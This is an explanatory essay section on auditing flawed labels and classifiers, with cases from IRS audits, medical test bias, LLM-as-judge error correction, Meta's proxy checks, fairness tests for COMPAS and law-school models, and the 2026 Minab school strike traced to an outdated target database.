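The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a sample of this kind, with nearly 72,000 randomly chosen tax returns that auditors checked line by line. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't use race to select returns. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the team used the random sample to work out whom the IRS would audit if it already knew the truth about everyone's taxes. Brown reports for the NNPA Newswire that the IRS would have audited more non-Black than Black taxpayers if it had picked people by how much tax they underreported.

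The label helps explain the difference. The IRS wanted to avoid audits that change nothing, and by that standard an audit that finds a $50 mistake counts the same as one that finds $50,000. Thomson Reuters quotes Tom Hertz, an IRS official who co-wrote the study, as saying that the agency would audit fewer Black claimants of a tax credit for low-paid workers if it designed its models to recover revenue instead. Hertz also said that the random audits take about 18 hours each. At that rate, 72,000 of them would take about 1.3 million hours, or a year's work for about 650 auditors.

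The evidence in an audit must also be independent of the classifier's inputs. *Incorporation bias* arises when the test being evaluated helps to determine the answer it is judged against. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* describes this error in three studies of how American police recognise people impaired by drugs. The studies used a field sobriety test in both the method they evaluated and their standard for impairment, so the method was bound to look accurate.

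Institutions often check only the people they flagged, as the Israeli army did when it estimated Lavender's error rate. This measures precision but not the miss rate. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 of 100,000 people, and a perfect check finds that 900 of them have the property, so precision is 90%. The classifier missed 10% of the people with the property if there are 1,000 of them in the whole population, but 90% if there are 9,000.

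According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes a test seem better at finding disease than it is, because nobody sees the cases it missed. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. In a study of a lung scan for blood clots, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Using a different check for some patients can bias the results in either direction, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

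To estimate how many cases it missed, the agency has to check people it didn't flag, and this takes a large sample when the property is rare. If it checks 300 of the 99,000 unflagged people and finds no cases, it can be 95% confident only that the share among them is no higher than about 1%. A 1% share would mean 990 missed people, more than the 900 it caught. To show that it had missed no more than about 100, it would need to check roughly 3,000 people and find no cases. It can manage with fewer checks by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where it expects most of the misses, and giving each person sampled there less weight in the estimate.

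### Correcting the total when the label is flawed

An institution that has measured how often its label is wrong can work backwards to the true rate. Suppose 10% of people carry a label, and an audit has shown that the labelling process catches 80% of true cases and clears 95% of everyone else. If the true share is π, then

0.10 = 0.80 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π)

The solution is π = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Of every 1,000 people, 67 have the property, and 53 of them carry the label. Of the 933 people without the property, 47 also carry the label, so only about 53% of the positive labels are right.

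Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general formula in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a newer use, in which language models grade text and make mistakes. With the miss rate and false alarm rate of the label, it is:

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

The formula works poorly if the label carries little information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a miss rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the labelled share changes the estimate by ten points.

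*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an extreme case, a language model that caught only about a fifth of the faults in automated customer transactions. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a model flags 10% of cases, the true share of faults is between 29% and 56%. If it flags none, the calculation can't recover the true share. For the same reason, an official count of zero civilian deaths is uninformative if the agency that produced it seldom identifies the dead.

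The error rates are also only estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 test pairs, the model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 that were not similar, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. With so few errors, the real rate could plausibly be from under 1% to 9%. If the model matched 5% of a new set of pairs, the share that were really similar could be about 5% or zero, depending on the real false alarm rate.

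If 0.1% of posts break a platform's rules, a labeller with a 1% false alarm rate will report about eleven times the true number. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses such errors and warns that correcting for them goes wrong if error rates differ between high-risk and low-risk items. Error rates also differ in the earlier hypothetical, where 20% of group A and 10% of group B have the property, but the record catches few true cases in A and most of those in B.

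| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the label | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 20% | 10% |
| Corrected with the average error rates of both groups | 10.6% | 19.4% |

The average error rates give the right total for the two groups together, 15%, but the estimates for each group are nearly the reverse of the truth. An auditor therefore has to measure error separately for every group that the police, doctors or tax inspectors may have treated differently. Even then, the formula corrects only the total. In the example with 10% labelled, about 47 of every 100 positive labels are wrong, but the formula can't identify which ones.

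### Using a small set of true outcomes

Institutions often know the true outcome for some people, but seldom for a random sample. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to decide whether such data can correct a proxy. The software checks for problems at four levels, because a correction suited to one problem can make another worse.

| Level | What it checks | Possible correction | What the correction assumes |
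|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the checked people resemble the whole population? | Give more weight to kinds of people whom the sample under-represents | People with the same recorded features have the same outcomes whether or not anyone checked them, and every kind of person had some chance of a check |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the true outcome person by person? | Subtract the average error, or rescale the scores | The checked people are representative and, for rescaling, the true probability rises with the score |
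| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right total or average? | Add the average gap between proxy and truth among the checked people | The checked people are representative, or weighting has made them so |
| Domain | Does the relation between proxy and truth hold in other places, periods or experiments? | Fit a line to past settings and apply it to the new one | The new setting varies around the same line as the old ones |

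Meta's estimate of how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams shows why the order matters. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, drawn from a queue in which suspicious accounts were overrepresented. They judged 31.9% of the reviewed accounts to be scams, but after reweighting, the estimate for the whole platform was 3.0%. One proxy, a scaled-up form of human review, had agreed closely with the experts on the reviewed accounts, but after reweighting it caught only 17.3% of scams. If the analysts had skipped the first level and corrected this proxy directly, they would have reported 10.7%. They rejected it, along with two proxies based on language models. Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.

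The 3.0% figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few accounts. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 accounts, of which 990 are suspicious and represent only themselves, while the other 10 are ordinary and represent 1,000 accounts each. By the standard formula for effective sample size, those 1,000 reviews give about as much precision as a random sample of 12. An agency that has checked only people it flagged can't use reweighting, because the people it didn't flag had no chance of being checked.

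Correction can also make an estimate worse when the proxy was nearly right, because a small sample adds random error. Darmon and colleagues prove that the estimate-level correction reduces the average squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than σ ÷ √n, where n is the number of checked people and σ measures how much the gap between proxy and truth varies from person to person. With 400 checked people and a σ of 0.4, correcting a bias of less than two percentage points would increase the average squared error.

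If the scores rank the wrong people highest, rescaling them without changing their order won't help, and the developer has to replace the model or the label. A proxy can also be useful for estimating averages even when it predicts individual outcomes poorly. Meta, for example, predicted which customers would fail to pay after 60 days. The predictions were imprecise for individuals, but in 23 of 27 comparisons they correctly showed whether a change to the product had raised or lowered the total. That was enough to choose between versions of a product, but it would not be enough for a court or an army, which makes decisions about individuals.

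### Comparing several imperfect proxies

When nobody can observe the property, an institution can compare its model with several outcomes that are flawed in different ways. In Allegheny County, for example, hospital injuries provided an outside check on the child welfare score. Amanda Coston, who led the earlier study of that county's hotline, proposes a formal version of this comparison in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The analyst names one or more *permissible proxies*, which are reasonable stand-ins for the property, and an *impermissible proxy*, such as race, which the model should not be predicting.

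The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible one. The model passes only if the data make this hypothesis very unlikely. It can still pass if its predictions correlate somewhat with race, because the true outcome may correlate with race too.

To run the test, the analyst rescales the model's scores separately for each outcome, into probabilities of that outcome. The analyst then measures how far each person's probabilities were from what happened to them, and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted. The model passes if the impermissible proxy ranks near the bottom more often than it would after random shuffling.

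Coston tried this test on a model that predicted first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which its scores predicted worse than all three proxies for 46% of students and better than all three for only 2%. It did not pass for race, which its scores predicted better than all three proxies for 91% of students. A version trained to remove information about race from its scores did not pass for race either.

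COMPAS did no better when Coston used rearrest within two years as the permissible proxy. It clearly failed the test when the impermissible proxy was being under 25, and narrowly failed when the impermissible proxy was being Black, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the limit for significance was 0.025.

The results for race and age are hard to interpret because the test makes lopsided outcomes look more predictable. About 93% of the law students were white. Someone who knew nothing else about them could give each a 93% chance of being white, and would on average be much closer to the truth than someone who gave each a 50% chance of above-median grades. Rescaling doesn't remove this advantage. There is separate evidence of a problem with the original model, which distinguished students by race with a ranking accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades. But the version trained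 to remove race had scores only weakly correlated with it (0.10), and may have failed the test mainly because so many students were white. A fairer test would measure how much the model improves on the base rate of each outcome.

Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, partly because the sample may be too small. If a model keeps failing on large samples, and the cause isn't that one outcome is much more common than the other, an agency would have good reason to reject the model and reconsider the label. Passing doesn't show that the model is valid, because the test rules out only one way of being wrong. A score could predict rearrest much better than race and still be a poor guide to crime, since rearrest is a flawed measure of crime.

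### Checking again when the facts change

A label that was right when recorded can be wrong years later. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. An American database still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's military. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

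The school building had once been part of the naval compound, but a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. Someone could have found the mistake with a recent satellite image or a web search.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so its reported findings come from unnamed people. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a software tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the record. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

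*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the military's software alerted officers to re-verify outdated targets, but commanders set the alerts aside. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to CNN's text on KEYT. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but the use of a building can change while its location stays the same.

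The New Indian Express reports that many people, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, reviewed the target before the strike, and their confidence in it stayed high. Each new reviewer adds little if all of them rely on the same record. Checking the target against the military's no-strike lists might not have helped either, because those lists come from the same outdated database. Central Command had also cut its civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

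Early accounts blamed people more than AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials traced the error to target lists that people had compiled over many years. But officials later told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too heavily on the Maven targeting software, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Maven's maker, Palantir, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

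The two accounts are compatible, because the mistake began in a record that people maintained, and misplaced trust in the software may have discouraged them from looking for it. The published reports don't show that an AI system chose the school by itself. Speed probably mattered more, since American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Even if only 2% of the correct records in a list of 1,000 fixed targets become wrong each year, about 13%, or 130, will be wrong after seven years. Before a campaign, a command could pick 200 of the targets at random and compare each with recent images and public sources. If 4 turned out to be civilian, the full list would probably contain between 5 and 50 civilian sites, and the command would have to check every target on the list.

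Such checks are partly a legal duty, because the customary laws of war, which applied in Iran, require attackers to verify targets (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A rule that suspends a target until someone has examined recent evidence protects civilians better than an alert that a commander can dismiss. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. These tools will help only if they use sources outside the database, because the old entry for Minab would still have listed the site as a naval facility when rechecked.

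### When no test is possible

Sometimes acting on a label destroys the evidence needed to test it. A missile that sinks a boat usually sinks its cargo too, and the Coast Guard's boarding results come from other boats. In other cases, the property is a legal judgement that no record can settle, such as whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities.

An institution can ask two qualified lawyers to judge the same files separately. If they disagree on 20% of the files, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The disagreement rate doesn't give a maximum, because they could agree and both be wrong. A model trained on their decisions would learn the errors they share.

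One response is to refuse to automate the decision. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues criticise predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and base decisions on the predictions. They argue that such systems, including COMPAS, share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the systems' claimed benefits. They would treat every application as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. The 2024 version, based on a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, argues that the flaws cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver what developers promise.

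This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when nobody can test the label. A developer who can't show how often a system is wrong about the property can't show that the system is accurate enough to justify killing or imprisoning anyone. The argument is about predictions of the future, but the same burden of proof applies to SKYNET and Lavender, which estimated what people already were.

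Refusing to automate doesn't remove the proxy, however. American officials used the label "military-age male" without a trained model, and judges who have no risk score still guess who will reoffend. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics of predictive optimisation, recommend comparing a system with what the institution would otherwise do, and judging it by its effect on decisions and outcomes.

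Liu and colleagues cite mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A Wisconsin system that predicted which pupils would drop out had weak effects or none. After New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion with a risk assessment in 2017, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 67%, but Liu and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of wider reforms. Even if the predicted label is flawed, these institutions can measure how many students graduate or how many people are detained, but an institution that carries out a strike can't check the outcome in this way if it never learns who died.

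The other response is to use a score only to decide where to look next, as when the IRS audits a suspicious return or a coastguard boards a suspicious boat. The score's precision can then be much lower, as long as the inquiry collects new evidence and can clear the person. An army that cannot investigate further before it fires can't claim to be using a score this way.

Investigating people also has drawbacks. A tax audit or a visit from a child welfare investigator can be frightening, and investigators may see ordinary behaviour as confirming a high score unless the agency hides the score from them, as Allegheny County does.

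An agency that can investigate 1,000 people a year could choose 900 by score and 100 at random from everyone else to learn whom it misses. It would find fewer offenders or children in danger among the random cases at first, but within a few years those cases would provide the audit sample it lacked.
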